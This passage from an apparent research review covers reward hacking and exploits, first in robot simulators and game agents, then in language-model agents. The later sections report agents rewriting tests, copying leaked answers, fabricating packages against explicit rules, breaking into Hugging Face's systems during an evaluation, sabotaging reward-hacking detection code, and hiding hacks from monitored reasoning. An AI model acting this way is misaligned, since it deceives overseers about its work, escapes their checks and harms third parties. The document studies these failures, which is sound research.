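The policies trained in the two most damaged copies stood still and never fell, while those from three of the moderately damaged copies fell in more than half their episodes. A worse simulator therefore does not necessarily produce a more dangerous policy. A moderately wrong simulator may still reward attempts to walk, whereas in a very wrong one, perhaps no leg movement reliably earns a reward, or the heads' predictions differ so much that the penalty outweighs any reward. Singh did not test these explanations.

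The policies that stood still ranked third and fourth of the nine pairs by return in the physics model. They beat the policies from the copy with 10% of its weights removed, even though those policies walked to some extent. Singh introduced the walking score because of this result.

Even the policies from the undamaged network fell in 37% of episodes. The laptop could run only 500 training updates per policy, while Li and colleagues used 2,500, so incomplete training may have caused many of the audit's falls. The comparison between simulators is therefore more informative than any single fall rate.

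### Better predictions, worse walking

Singh next fine-tuned the released network in small increments on data from the physics model in which the policies would be tested. The aim was to find out when policies trained in the network stopped walking and whether any check could predict this. The study tested 18 fine-tuned copies, some after as few as five training steps. All 18 predicted the robot's motion better than the original network did, both one step and eight steps ahead. Yet 13 of them failed, meaning that at least two of the two or three policies trained in each scored below 0.15 for walking or broke down in training. At the original learning rate, 20 steps of fine-tuning were enough to cause failure.

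Of the 40 policies in this study, 27 failed, and 21 of those fell in more than half their episodes. Four others fell in 30% to 49% of theirs, close to the 31% and 35% for the original network's own policies. Only two of the 27 failed harmlessly, mostly staying upright without walking, with fall rates of 6% and 0%.

The contrast with the policies that passed is weaker than it appears from those numbers. Among the policies Singh lists, those that failed fell in an average of 68% of episodes, compared with 48% for those that passed. The walking score is also zero for every step after a fall, so falling itself makes a policy more likely to count as failed.

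The problem did not show up in the prediction error because Singh measured the error on recordings of a competent policy walking. An untrained policy stumbles, so it needs sensible predictions about stumbling before it can learn a steady gait. Fine-tuning may have improved the predictions for steady walking while making them worse elsewhere. Singh considers this kind of explanation but has not established the cause.

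Among the original simulator and its 18 copies, those with lower prediction error eight steps ahead tended to produce policies that walked worse. The rank correlation between accuracy and walking was roughly −0.4, where −1 would mean an exactly reversed order. The three copies with the lowest eight-step error all failed. Error over two seconds was a little better, but the evidence did not settle whether it ranked the simulators usefully at all. In the earlier comparison of the released network with its damaged copies, however, the three versions with the lowest errors were the three whose policies walked: the undamaged network and its two most lightly altered copies. Prediction error can therefore detect severe damage, but it did not detect the smaller changes that ruined a policy.

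### Running a trusted policy inside the simulator

A different check, the "walk test", did better. Singh took the policy released by Li and colleagues, which was known to walk, ran it inside each learned simulator, and measured how well the simulated robot followed its commands and how much the network's heads disagreed. Each measure had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with how well new policies trained in the same simulator walked.

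In the walk test, the policy responds to each of the simulator's predictions, whereas recorded commands stay the same whatever the simulator predicts. If the imagined robot tilts, the policy tries to correct the tilt, and the simulator must then predict the effect of the correction. Policy training relies on the same loop. One simulator that Singh trained from scratch was more accurate than the released network at 1, 8 and 100 steps. But when the trusted policy ran inside it, the imagined robot fell in 39% of episodes, compared with none in the released network.

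The test has weaknesses. All 19 simulators in the ranking descend from the released network, so the test may only measure how far fine-tuning moved each one from the original. A team building its first simulator may not have a trusted policy to run. A trusted policy also doesn't search for errors, so a simulator could pass while containing an exploit that a new policy would find. The result also comes from one of Singh's secondary analyses, and the primary ones were inconclusive.

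### When the penalty makes falling the best choice

Singh's 6-million-step simulator had five heads and used the disagreement penalty. During 2,000 updates, the policy learned to end imagined episodes immediately, shortening them from 228 steps to one.

Suppose walking earns 1 per step, standing still earns 0.2, and λ is 1. In the released network, disagreement between the heads averaged 0.46 while the trusted policy walked, so walking would earn 0.54 per step after the penalty. In the simulators that Singh trained from scratch, the disagreement was between 1.08 and 2.04. At a disagreement of 1.5, walking would lose 0.5 per step. If disagreement were close to zero for a motionless robot, standing still would be the best option, as it seems to have been for Li and colleagues' robots when λ was too high. But if disagreement were 0.5 even for standing still, each step of standing would lose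 0.3, and 100 steps would lose 30. A policy that fell on the first step would lose far less, because falling ends the episode and stops the penalties.

A safeguard against exploiting this simulator gave the policies trained in it an incentive to fall over. In the physics model, their walking score dropped from 0.017 to 0.000. Standing still would have scored 0.069, so the robot probably fell almost immediately.

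Adjusting λ may not be enough to fix this, because the disagreement understates the true error by a factor that grows as the network predicts further ahead. Singh found that the released network's disagreement would have to be 6.6 times as large to match its errors one step ahead, and 31 times as large after 100 steps. A λ that is right at the start of an imagined episode is therefore nearly five times too small two seconds later. The heads also share 89% of the parameters behind each prediction, which limits how much their predictions can differ. Five separately trained networks were twice as well calibrated after 100 steps, but still far overconfident.

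Making the simulator itself pessimistic, by training it against the policy, has a similar drawback. Qiao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) found in *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning* that RAMBO, a method of this kind, can severely underestimate the value of actions and make training unstable.

The imagined reward is not enough to tell whether the penalty weight λ is right, because if the penalty is too weak, the policy can earn high imagined rewards by exploiting the simulator's errors. Checking λ, like checking the temperature in Doom, requires running the policies outside the learned simulator, including the ones that collide.

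## What game and simulation agents do when the exploit is removed

Retraining a real robot after an exploit stops working is slow and can damage the robot. In a game or simulator, researchers can fix the bug and keep training the same policy without that risk. Most of the evidence on whether policies replace a lost exploit with a new one comes from these patched environments, where a known exploit no longer works.

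### How further training leads to a new exploit

After a patch, a frozen policy responds to each observation as it did before. It may keep repeating an action that no longer works, as the wall-sliding agents did, but it doesn't learn a new exploit.

If a policy continues training after the exploit is removed, failure changes its parameters. Many game agents learn with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), in which a second output estimates the return to expect from each situation. Training makes an action more likely when it leads to a higher return than the estimate, and less likely when the return is lower. After a patch, the old exploit earns less than the estimate, so the policy uses it less and tries other actions more often. The estimate also falls, because returns are now lower. A modest return that would have been below the estimate before the patch is now above it, so training reinforces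 the actions that produced it, whether they are the intended behaviour or another exploit.

A simple model shows which one is likely to win. Let pᵢ be the share of attempts in which a policy tries behaviour i, rᵢ the reward for it, and r̄ the average reward over all attempts. Suppose that training changes the shares at the rate

dpᵢ/dt = pᵢ (rᵢ − r̄).

The factor pᵢ matters because a policy learns little about a behaviour that it rarely tries. Suppose a policy is using an exploit in almost every attempt when a patch cuts the exploit's reward to 0. The policy tries a different exploit, with a reward of 0.8, in 1% of attempts, and does the intended task, with a reward of 1, in 0.01%. In this model, the new exploit overtakes the old one after 5.7 units of time, but the intended behaviour takes 23 units to overtake the new exploit, despite its higher reward. If the new exploit also had a reward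 of 1, the intended behaviour would never account for more than 1% of attempts.

The easiest way for a policy to gain reward is through a behaviour that it already tries fairly often and that earns a reasonable amount. Real training is more complicated, because learning one behaviour also changes how a network performs others, and a behaviour that never occurs in the training data can't be reinforced.

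*Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery* (2026) provides some evidence that repeated training runs find the same easy exploits. It describes automated testing of the ice-hockey game NHL26, in which agents learn to score against the game's own goalkeeper and so reveal its weaknesses. In 20 independent runs of ordinary training, nine agents settled on a snapshot and 11 on a backhand, all from similar positions. According to the paper, ordinary training is likely to find few other exploits until the developers improve the goalkeeper enough to stop those shots.

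### Hide-and-seek

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek. At each step, the hiders got a reward of 1 if all of them were out of sight and -1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers got the opposite. The seekers couldn't move for the first 40% of each game, which gave the hiders time to drag boxes and ramps and lock them in place.

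Dharna and colleagues describe a series of patches. In early versions the floor had no edge, so the hiders used their head start to run away indefinitely, holding an object between themselves and the seekers. The researchers enclosed the floor with walls and added a penalty for leaving the play area. The agents then found two errors in the physics. Hiders pushed ramps into a corner at the right angle to force them through the wall, where the seekers couldn't use them. Seekers learned to "surf" on boxes. An agent can push itself along whether or not it is touching the ground, so a seeker standing on a box and gripping it could ride the box up to the hiders' fort and jump in.

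In the original accounts, this looks less like a chain in which each patch caused the next exploit. Dharna and colleagues write that the hiders always won by running away. But according to Packt Hub's summary of OpenAI's blog post about the experiment, hiders learned to run endlessly only "in rare cases" when there was no penalty. The seekers learned box surfing much later, after 380 million games, in response to a change in the hiders' play. Seekers had been using ramps to climb into forts, and the hiders had learned to lock the ramps at the edge of the play area. A seeker could still climb a locked ramp, so it brought a box there and surfed back. The hiders responded by locking the boxes too. Baker and colleagues did not need to patch anything for the agents to change strategies, because each team kept removing the other's source of reward.

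Ramp removal fits the patching story better. After losing one exploit, the hiders found another that depended on a wall, which was part of the patch according to Dharna and colleagues. None of these accounts gives a date for ramp removal, so it is unclear whether it came before or after box surfing.

Baker and colleagues report a comparison that is a partial control. They trained agents in seven versions of the game, which differed in the number of agents and boxes, the amount of randomness, and whether there were walls. In all three versions with walls, play went through six stages, from simple chasing to box surfing and the defence against it. The four versions without walls reached only two or four stages, so box surfing never appeared. In two of them, the hiders ran away behind boxes instead. We would expect this if an easy exploit kept the agents from discovering harder ones. But the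 versions without walls also lacked the interior walls that hiders use to build forts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of preventing escape.

Another experiment in the same paper tested what a penalty does to an unwanted strategy. In this game, seekers collected food, and hiders lost reward for every piece collected. The researchers hoped the hiders would build a large fort around the food. Instead, the hiders pushed the seekers into a corner during the preparation phase, when seekers couldn't move, and walled them in with boxes. The researchers had been penalising hiders for going near the outer wall once the preparation phase was over, and they tried two other versions of that penalty:

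| Penalty for hiders near the wall | Training needed before they trapped the seekers | How they did it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35 billion samples | One hider stayed in the corner with the seekers |
| After the preparation phase | 70 billion samples | The hiders pushed the seekers into the corner, then got out |
| Throughout the game | 140 billion samples | The hiders stayed near the centre and pushed with a long box |

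Each stricter penalty doubled the training required and changed the method, but the seekers ended up in the corner every time. Pushing an opponent broke no rule and didn't depend on faulty physics, so this was not a simulator exploit. The penalty was also meant to keep hiders near the food, not to protect the seekers. But penalizing one way of carrying out a strategy can delay the strategy without preventing it. A researcher who stopped training at 100 billion samples would have concluded that the strictest penalty worked.

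Sequences like these may eventually end. Baker and colleagues thought their main hide-and-seek game would probably produce no further stages after the sixth.

### The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge

According to Dharna and colleagues, a similar sequence occurred in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a combat benchmark. After the designers patched an exploit in which agents farmed their enemies' shields, agents learned to leave the area under their control and let the game's built-in AI fight for them.

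Some StarCraft II units have shields that grow back if nobody attacks them for a while. The benchmark rewarded damage to shields as well as to health. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of its designers, told Dharna and colleagues that the agents would pass up a chance to kill such a unit, wait for its shields to recover, and then shoot them down again. *SMAClite* (2023), a lightweight version of the benchmark, describes how SMAC scales the reward:

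reward = 20 × (health and shields removed) / (total enemy health, shields and bonuses).

The intended maximum reward for a whole battle is 20. Suppose there is one enemy with 100 points of health and 50 of shields, and no bonuses. Killing it outright earns 20. Each time the agents let the shields recover and shoot them down again, they earn another 6.7, so doing this three times earns as much as the kill. The main drawback is that this takes time, and the benchmark counts a battle that runs out of time as a defeat.

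The first-hand accounts don't support Dharna and colleagues' order of events. Jakob Foerster, who described the agents that left the area, places them in the "first experiments" and says that the team was training "without reward shaping", meaning without intermediate rewards such as those for damage. Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues (2019), in *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge*, describe such a setting, which gives a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing for damage, so farming shields would have been pointless. The two exploits therefore probably arose under different rewards, and leaving the area may well have come first. If so, SMAC had two exploitable flaws, but a patch didn't cause agents to move from one to the other.

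The 2019 paper mentions neither exploit, but it describes a change that would have made leaving the area less attractive. An idle unit in StarCraft II normally fights back when attacked. Samvelyan and colleagues replaced the agents' units with copies that never do, to limit the influence of the game's AI and encourage the agents to find their own tactics. The documentation for WhiRL's *SMAC*, the released software, also describes these special units for people adding new scenarios. Dharna and colleagues describe the repair differently, as a change to the boundary logic.

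The patch seems to have only partly fixed the shield flaw. *SMAClite* warns that returns in SMAC can still exceed 20 because health and shields regenerate. Agents don't necessarily still farm this regeneration, because the default reward in the 2019 paper can also include bonuses for kills and for winning the battle, and a large enough bonus would make farming a poor use of time.

### What the anecdotes leave out

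The hide-and-seek and StarCraft examples show that agents can find several exploits in the same environment, but they are weak evidence of how often a patch leads to a new one. Neither includes the number of training runs in which each exploit appeared. No one kept training a copy of the agents without the patch, so some of the later exploits might have appeared anyway. OpenAI wrote in its post that agents exploit their environments in unintended ways "quite often", but gave no figure.

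Dharna and colleagues also collected their stories because they were surprising, and a patch that simply works is not very surprising. Their collection does include one such patch. An agent learning to play Pokémon Red earned reward for reaching screens unlike those it had already seen. It left the first house and then stayed in the starting town, where animated water, flowers and passers-by kept producing new screens. Its developer, Peter Whidden, raised the threshold for what counted as new, and the agent then explored the rest of the map. The flaw was in the reward, but the agent was in the same position as one that had lost a simulator exploit, and its next easiest source of reward happened to be the exploration Whidden wanted.

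*First return, then explore* (2020) reports that one version of the Go-Explore algorithm learned to sacrifice lives in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, because dying carried no penalty and could move the player past a hazard or back to a room's entrance. The agent often reached the treasure room on its last life, where a bug in the emulated game stopped it from reaching the next level. The researchers ended each episode at the first death, so dying no longer helped the agent.

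The wall-sliding agents are better evidence because researchers measured their success before the repair, after it, and again after further training. That training recovered many of the lost successes without a new exploit. But the experiment removed only one feature from one simulator.

### Two game updates, reversed rule by rule

Wang, Guo and colleagues ran a more thorough experiment in *What an RL agent relearns, retains and overlooks* (November 2026). They trained an agent named SpireZero to play *Slay the Spire 2*, a single-player card game then still in development. The player adds cards to a deck while fighting through three acts, and has to beat two final bosses in a row. A game takes several hundred decisions. SpireZero learned only from its own games, using PPO, with a separate copy for each of the six playable characters. By the end of the study, it won 73% of games on average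 with the five original characters at the highest difficulty.

The game's developers released two updates during training. For each update, Wang and colleagues compared the old and new code and built switches that restored individual old rules. Because a random seed determines a game's cards, enemies and events, the same frozen policy could play the same 2,000 games under the old rules, the new rules, or the new rules with one change undone, a controlled comparison that the anecdotes lack.

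The first update, version 0.113, changed 57 cards, 69 relics (items with lasting effects) and 35 monsters. At that point the agents were winning roughly 40% to 60% of their games. Without retraining, their win rates fell by up to 10 percentage points, and fell most for agents that had relied most on weakened cards. For the Ironclad character, nearly the whole loss came from one card, Forgotten Ritual. Playing it had always given the player energy, which is needed to play other cards. After the update, it gave energy only if the player had already "exhausted" another card that turn (removed it from the fight). Restoring the card's old rule brought back all 10 points.

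The second update, version 0.114, mostly changed a recently added character, the Fool. Before running any games, Wang and colleagues read the list of changes and predicted in writing that the Fool would do worse and the other five characters would be unaffected. As expected, the Fool's win rate fell from 55% to 21%, while the other characters' win rates changed by less than one point on average.

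| | Ironclad, version 0.113 | Fool, version 0.114 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss without retraining | 10 points | 34 points |
| Source of the loss | One card | 40 cards, none worth more than a few points |
| Recovery with further training | The whole loss in three to five hours | 10 points after 300 million decisions |

The Ironclad recovered with about 3% of the experience that training from scratch had needed, but the Fool regained its wins no faster than it had first learned to play. When Wang and colleagues put the repaired Ironclad policy back in the previous version of the game, it played as well as a copy that had stayed there throughout.

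The difference in speed is real but smaller than "hours" against "300 million decisions" suggests, because 300 million decisions take roughly 11 to 29 hours at the training speeds reported in the study. In that time the Fool regained about as many points as the Ironclad had lost in total. The Fool was also a newer character and had lost over three times as much, so the number of cards involved was not the only difference between the two cases. With only two updates, it is hard to know how much of the delay came from the damage being spread out.

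Wang and colleagues also found that retraining can hurt a policy even without a patch. They took an Ironclad agent that won 73% of its games and trained it for another 40 million decisions. Its win rate fell to between 5% and 11% with learning steps of the size usual for PPO, but held steady with the study's much smaller steps. If a policy does worse after a patch and some retraining, the retraining may therefore be the cause. Long training on the old rules did not itself slow adaptation. A network that had already made 3.5 billion decisions adapted to a new version of the game as fast as a fresh copy that had only been trained to imitate it.

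### The card that the agent stopped taking

After an update changed Forgotten Ritual's rule, the Ironclad agent stopped taking the card instead of learning to use it under the new rule. The agent had taken it in three out of four opportunities before the update, but that rate halved within about 35 million decisions of training and soon reached zero.

Wang and colleagues then restored the card's original rule. With training paused, the adapted agent was offered the card 156 times and never took it. When training resumed, the agent still didn't take the card for roughly another 200 million decisions. It eventually started again because the game sometimes puts a copy of the card in the player's hand by chance during a fight. The agent's preference for the card took 400 to 500 million decisions to recover to half its former level, more than ten times as long as it had taken to fall by half.

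Part of that gap arises because the fall is timed from 75% to half of that, while the climb back starts from almost zero. In the simple model above, climbing from 0.1% to 37.5% takes about four times as long as falling from 75% to 37.5%, even if the difference in reward is equally large in both directions. The rest is plausibly due to missing experience, since an agent learns that a card is bad by taking it but gets no such feedback about a good card it avoids.

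The agent had the same trouble with cards that had improved. The second update strengthened 12 of the Fool's cards. The agent had almost never taken eight of them before the update, and it still almost never took them after 300 million decisions of further training.

The agent had even more trouble learning a strategy that helps only after several steps. Under its new rule, Forgotten Ritual needed another card to be played first. When the researchers played that card for the agent, the agent often followed with Forgotten Ritual, so it could recognise when the condition was met. But it seldom played the setup card itself. AlphaDefect, another research group's agent for the same game, behaved the same way.

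Giving an agent the missing experience helped. In half of its training games, the researchers made it take every card from the family that works by exhausting other cards, but they did not train the policy to imitate these forced choices. In the other games, the agent began to choose such cards itself. It started with Stoke, which is useful alone, then added Feel No Pain, which needs Stoke, and finally Dark Embrace, which needs both.

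### How far this applies to exploits

Forgotten Ritual was a strong card, not a bug, so the agent that relied on it was playing the game as intended. The agent had also learned to build decks, manage its health and fight with other cards, and it still had those skills when the card became weak. A policy that earned all its reward by running off the edge of a map would have learned much less that is useful after a patch. The Ironclad's quick recovery is therefore probably a better guide to minor exploits, which add a little to an otherwise competent policy, than to exploits that replace the task. The wall-sliding agents are closer to the Ironclad, because they could already find their way around a building.

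If a frozen policy does badly in a patched environment, researchers can use the method of undoing one change at a time, putting a single bug back to see whether the policy's return recovers. This would show whether the policy failed because it lost an exploit or because of an ordinary mismatch, which is difficult to tell from failures on a real machine. In *Slay the Spire 2*, the effects of individual changes nearly added up. Wang and colleagues built 12 artificial updates, each from a random half of the changes in version 0.113, and the summed individual effects had a correlation of 0.98 with the measured effects of the updates. The effects of bugs may not add up this way, because some exploits need two bugs at once, and fixing either would remove the whole gain.

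Policies are slow to return to options they have abandoned, so patching an exploit may not restore the intended behaviour. While an exploit earns more reward than the task, training pushes the policy away from the task. Once the exploit is gone, the task is the better choice, but the policy hardly ever tries it, as with the restored card. If the task takes a long series of correct steps, as most robot tasks do, the policy may not relearn it without help, such as training episodes that start partway through.

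The same delay can also help. If a later version of the software accidentally brings back an old bug, a policy that has since been retrained may go a long time without exploiting it, while an old frozen copy would exploit it at once.

SpireZero provides no evidence on whether retraining leads to new exploits, because its reward gave the agent few opportunities for them. The agent earned 1 for a win, plus small bonuses for climbing floors and beating the boss at the end of each act. An agent trained for nearly a billion decisions without the bonuses played equally well. The researchers wanted the agent to win, so when an update made one way of winning worse, the next easiest source of reward was another legitimate way to win. The hide-and-seek agents were also rewarded for achieving the game's goal, but a gap in their simulator's physics made that reward easier to earn.

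## Language-model agents whose training environments are patched

A language-model agent is a large language model connected to tools, so it can read files, run commands and respond to the results. Most of the evidence on such agents comes from programming. In a typical training task, the agent receives a software project with a fault or a missing feature and earns a reward if the project's tests pass after its changes. Unlike SpireZero, which had few ways to earn reward without winning games, a coding agent has many ways to make the tests pass without doing the work.

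### What differs from a robot

The flaws are mostly in the software around the task, such as a test suite that accepts wrong solutions, a lenient grader, or a leftover file containing the answer. A leftover file makes training differ from the real job, because a developer who asks for a new feature does not already have the finished code in another folder. A weak test suite is closer to a badly written reward. Researchers usually call exploiting either one "reward hacking", and few studies separate the two.

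A coding agent may keep its exploit after deployment because real projects have weak tests too, whereas a robot that learned to drive through simulated table legs can't do so on a real floor. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) describes attempts to write solutions that pass a task's tests but behave differently from the correct solution. The tasks came from three public sets of programming tasks. One-shot attempts succeeded on 23 of 100 sampled tasks in SWE-bench Pro V2, 9 of 112 in DeepSWE and 2 of 62 in Terminal-Bench 4.1. More persistent attempts would probably succeed on more.

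A language-model agent can also read an error message and search for another exploit within the same task, whereas the wall-sliding agents kept pushing at the same spot.

The harm an agent can do depends on its permissions rather than its weight or speed. Stopping is usually safe, because a coding agent that does nothing leaves the files as they were, so the danger comes from an agent that keeps going.

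### Answers left in the training environment

In *Maco-RL*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained language models on a mixture of office, terminal and programming tasks. In one of their environments, CodeWorld, the agent had to add a feature to an existing project. Copies of the finished code remained in build folders, installed packages and download caches. In one early run, the agent used these copies in 12.33% of all attempts and 42.84% of the attempts that earned a reward. On bug-fixing tasks, agents also looked up the official fix in the project's version history.

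Those two percentages imply that at most 29% of attempts earned any reward, and at most about 16% earned it without a leak. If the agent had kept behaving the same way after the repair, it could have lost more than 40% of its rewarded attempts.

Zhang and colleagues removed the copies and the revealing history, and protected the test files from changes. They don't report scores from before and after the repair, so its effect is unknown. Their finished models did better than the original ones on five benchmarks, but that comparison reflects the whole training programme. They also saw agents use the same kinds of leak on two of the public benchmarks, so a score from an uncleaned benchmark would overstate what an agent can do.

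Other developers take similar precautions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing later version history and other traces of the solution, and testing each submission in a separate environment. A language model also examined the submissions that passed, and those it classified as successful hacks received no reward.

In a smaller experiment, reported in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 3 billion parameters on mathematics problems whose prompts included the correct answer, disguised as the problem's ID number. The model learned to copy the number. When the researchers removed the number without further training, the model failed because it could not solve the problems itself. It also failed when they substituted a wrong number, because it still copied what it was given. Its written reasoning often looked like an honest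 attempt, so a user could receive a plausible solution that ended in a false answer.

Some flaws need more than one repair. In the office tasks of Zhang and colleagues, a lenient grader gave full marks to an attempt in which the software had rejected 90 badly formed commands. Two training steps later, all 256 attempts in the batch contained rejected commands, and the agent soon stopped earning reward. The researchers then made three successive changes:

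| Repair | Training restarted from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract 0.1 for each badly formed command, with a minimum reward of zero | Step 70 | Performance deteriorated again at step 146 |
| Also shorten the attempts | Step 130 | Reward collapsed again at step 187 |
| Also end the attempt with zero reward at the first badly formed command | Step 170 | Stable until at least step 270 |

With the penalty alone, ten mistakes cancelled a perfect reward, and further mistakes added no penalty. The rejected commands did not themselves earn any reward, so this was less an exploit than a failure to discourage a bad habit. Zhang and colleagues restarted from an earlier copy of the model each time, so their record doesn't show whether the repairs would have corrected a model that had already broken down.

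### Simulated rules with a patch for every loophole

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) made patching part of training in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*. They built 72 simulated rule systems. Thirty-two came from real regulations, on subjects such as airline tickets and drug patents, with loopholes that authorities later closed or restricted. Another 20 were invented systems with planted loopholes, and the last 20 moved those same systems to fictional worlds.

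The model read the rules and the scoring system, and wrote a plan to score highly. Nobody asked it to look for loopholes. A second, frozen language model worked out what actions the plan involved, simulated their consequences and calculated a score. After each round, the training software turned every successful exploit into a rule against it and added the rule to the next prompt.

A plan that violated one of these patches received a reward of 0, so an old exploit earned nothing once a patch covered it. Any other plan received 0.5, plus up to 1 for its rank among the valid plans in its group, and another 0.5 if it beat the best score so far.

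In ten rounds of six plans each, the trained model found 61% of the loopholes in the real regulations. A frozen copy that saw its own growing list of patches found 43%, and a frozen copy that wrote 60 plans without any patches found 54%, so changing the parameters helped on these rules. But in the fictional worlds, the trained model found 52% of the planted loopholes, while the frozen copy without patches found 61%. The model evidently had much of its ability to find loopholes before this training, and it may have read about some of the real loopholes in its earlier training data.

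Liu and colleagues extended the training to 100 rounds on five of the real rule systems:

| Rule system | Loopholes found | Patches at the end | Round with the best score | Pass rate in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government purchasing | 46 | 42 | 50 | 0% |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 0 | 17% |
| Basketball salary cap | 12 | 12 | 36 | 0% |
| Drug patents | 64 | 58 | 12 | 0% |
| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 1 | 0% |

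The model found loopholes throughout, but its later plans often used the same mechanism described in more compliant language, as in the drug-patent and credit-card systems. Liu and colleagues explain that many patches banned the visible form of an exploit but not its mechanism. For example, a school that earns money for its graduation rate might expel weak students before their exams. If a rule bans expelling them, the school can still raise the rate in the same way by advising them to transfer.

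The disguised plans were not very successful, though. Most of the best scores came early, and the pass rate had fallen to zero in four of the five systems by the last round. Patching seems to have made the exploits much less effective without stopping the model from proposing them.

The five systems ended with 198 patches for 219 loopholes. The procedure writes a patch for each successful exploit, so this ratio doesn't measure how many patches are needed to close a loophole. To estimate that number, Liu and colleagues asked a language model for the smallest set of independent rules that would close each one. Loopholes from the trained model needed about as many rules as those from an evolutionary search that left the model's weights unchanged. But when the researchers tested both sets against the same growing list of patches for five rounds, the trained model's loopholes remained exploitable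 markedly longer.

No comparison included a model trained without patches, so the later loopholes might have appeared anyway. The exploits were also written plans in a simulation, and another language model judged them. A loophole in a real regulation would exist outside the simulator too, so it is not a simulator exploit.

*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes a model that abandoned an exploit and later returned to it, although the environment was never patched. The model could earn reward by solving a programming problem or by rewriting the test that judged its solution. At first it often rewrote the test, but its solutions usually failed the new version. It then switched to honest attempts, solved few of the harder problems, and went back to rewriting tests, using a different strategy. Preventing an exploit from earning reward may therefore bring only a temporary improvement if the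 model can't earn much reward by doing the task.

### How exploits can spread to other misconduct

Training on exploits can change a model's behaviour in tasks where the exploit is of no use. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They started with a pretrained model that had not yet been trained as an assistant and taught it how to cheat on coding tests, either with invented documents or in the prompt. Then they used reinforcement learning to train it on coding environments from Anthropic's production training that they knew to be exploitable.

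The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave elsewhere in ways that the training had not rewarded. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. When they asked it simple questions about its goals, roughly half of its responses included reasoning about how to appear well behaved while hiding other aims.

One proposed explanation is that the model has learned from human writing that people who cheat tend to do other bad things, so learning to cheat makes it act like such a person. The researchers tested this by adding a line to the training prompt that presented reward hacking as acceptable. The model still cheated in more than 99% of attempts, but its misconduct in other tests fell by 75% to 90%. The spread of misconduct therefore depended largely on whether the cheating was presented as acceptable,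 which is hard to explain if the model had only learned a general habit of exploiting flaws.

Preventing the model from cheating during training also worked. A patch that comes later has no such effect on a frozen model.

The researchers deliberately taught the exploits and chose vulnerable environments, so the 12% figure is not an estimate for released models. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) used a similar method and supports the first part of their result, that models learn to use the exploits. Four other language models learned about exploits from invented documents, and all four came to use them in training even though the prompt didn't mention reward hacking. That result doesn't show whether using exploits leads to sabotage.

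Liu and colleagues found a narrower kind of spread, in the skill of finding loopholes. They trained a model only on real regulations, saved copies at different stages, and then tested those copies on the invented and fictional systems. On both, the best copy found over 15 percentage points more of the planted loopholes than a model trained directly on those systems. Picking the best of several copies probably exaggerates the advantage. Still, a model can apparently learn a way of searching that works on rules it has never seen, so patching the loopholes it encountered in training won't remove the skill.

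### Penalties that hide an exploit

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, which gives developers a chance to notice an exploit. If a training penalty applies to that reasoning, the model can avoid the penalty by no longer mentioning the exploit.

Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives results from a small training run that was not part of any released model. According to the report, as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the use of words related to reward hacking fell by 61% during training, while features of the model's solutions associated with reward hacking rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them grew from 11.2% to 36.4%.

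If the model had started with 100 hacks and the number had grown by the same 26%, silent hacks would have risen from 11 to 46, while openly mentioned ones would have fallen from 89 to 80. A developer who counted suspicious words would have seen an improvement, even though total hacks had risen to 126 and silent ones had roughly quadrupled.

In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, the amount of hacking-related language stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that pressure on the reasoning caused the model to stop mentioning hacking in the other run. The figures come from one small run, so the size of the effect could be quite different in another model.

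A model can also hide an exploit when nobody penalises its reasoning. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* compares prompts that range from requesting reward hacking to prohibiting it. Prohibitions delayed and reduced the hacking in all four models but did not prevent it, and models given those prompts often hid or disguised the hacking in their written reasoning. One model recognised the exploits as reward hacks but described its own use of them as a way to prevent reward hacking.

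In the Anthropic study, ordinary safety training hid the wider misconduct in a different way. The training prompts resembled chatbot conversations. Afterwards the model behaved well in tests that also resembled conversations, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. A developer who tested only conversations would have concluded that the problem was gone.

### Tasks with no honest solution

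Once an exploit is removed, an agent can still earn its reward by doing the task, if the task is possible. Several researchers have set tasks that no honest solution can pass, so the agent has to stop, report the obstacle or cheat. The models were not trained during the tests below, so any exploit came from what they already knew or found during the task.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents caused harm outside a cybersecurity evaluation when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, notes that some of the evaluation's tasks were impossible as configured, and that the agents looked for workarounds instead of reporting the defects. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated in August 2026 and found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly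 to learn how the evaluation was scored.

Matter (2026), in *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, studied agents preparing software projects so that their tests would run. Each project needed a package that the agent had no legitimate way to obtain. In one comparison, the agent used an existing system called SetupX and wrote a fake package in all 16 runs when no rule prohibited it. Adding a rule against this to the prompt reduced the rate to 15 of 24 runs. Some agents mentioned the rule and then broke it. One called its fake package "the expected environment setup, not a test workaround".

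Matter then built a simpler agent and compared different instructions. The table gives the number of runs, out of 16, in which the agent made the tests pass by cheating:

| What the agent received | Qwen3.5-Plus | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| No added measures | 16 | 16 |
| A tool for reporting problems | 16 | 16 |
| A general policy against reward hacking | 16 | 16 |
| The policy and the tool | 16 | 5 |
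| The policy, the tool and a specific rule against replacing packages | 2 | 0 |
| A specific rule in the prompt | 3 | 0 |
| A specific rule in the prompt, and a tool that ends the run | 0 | 0 |

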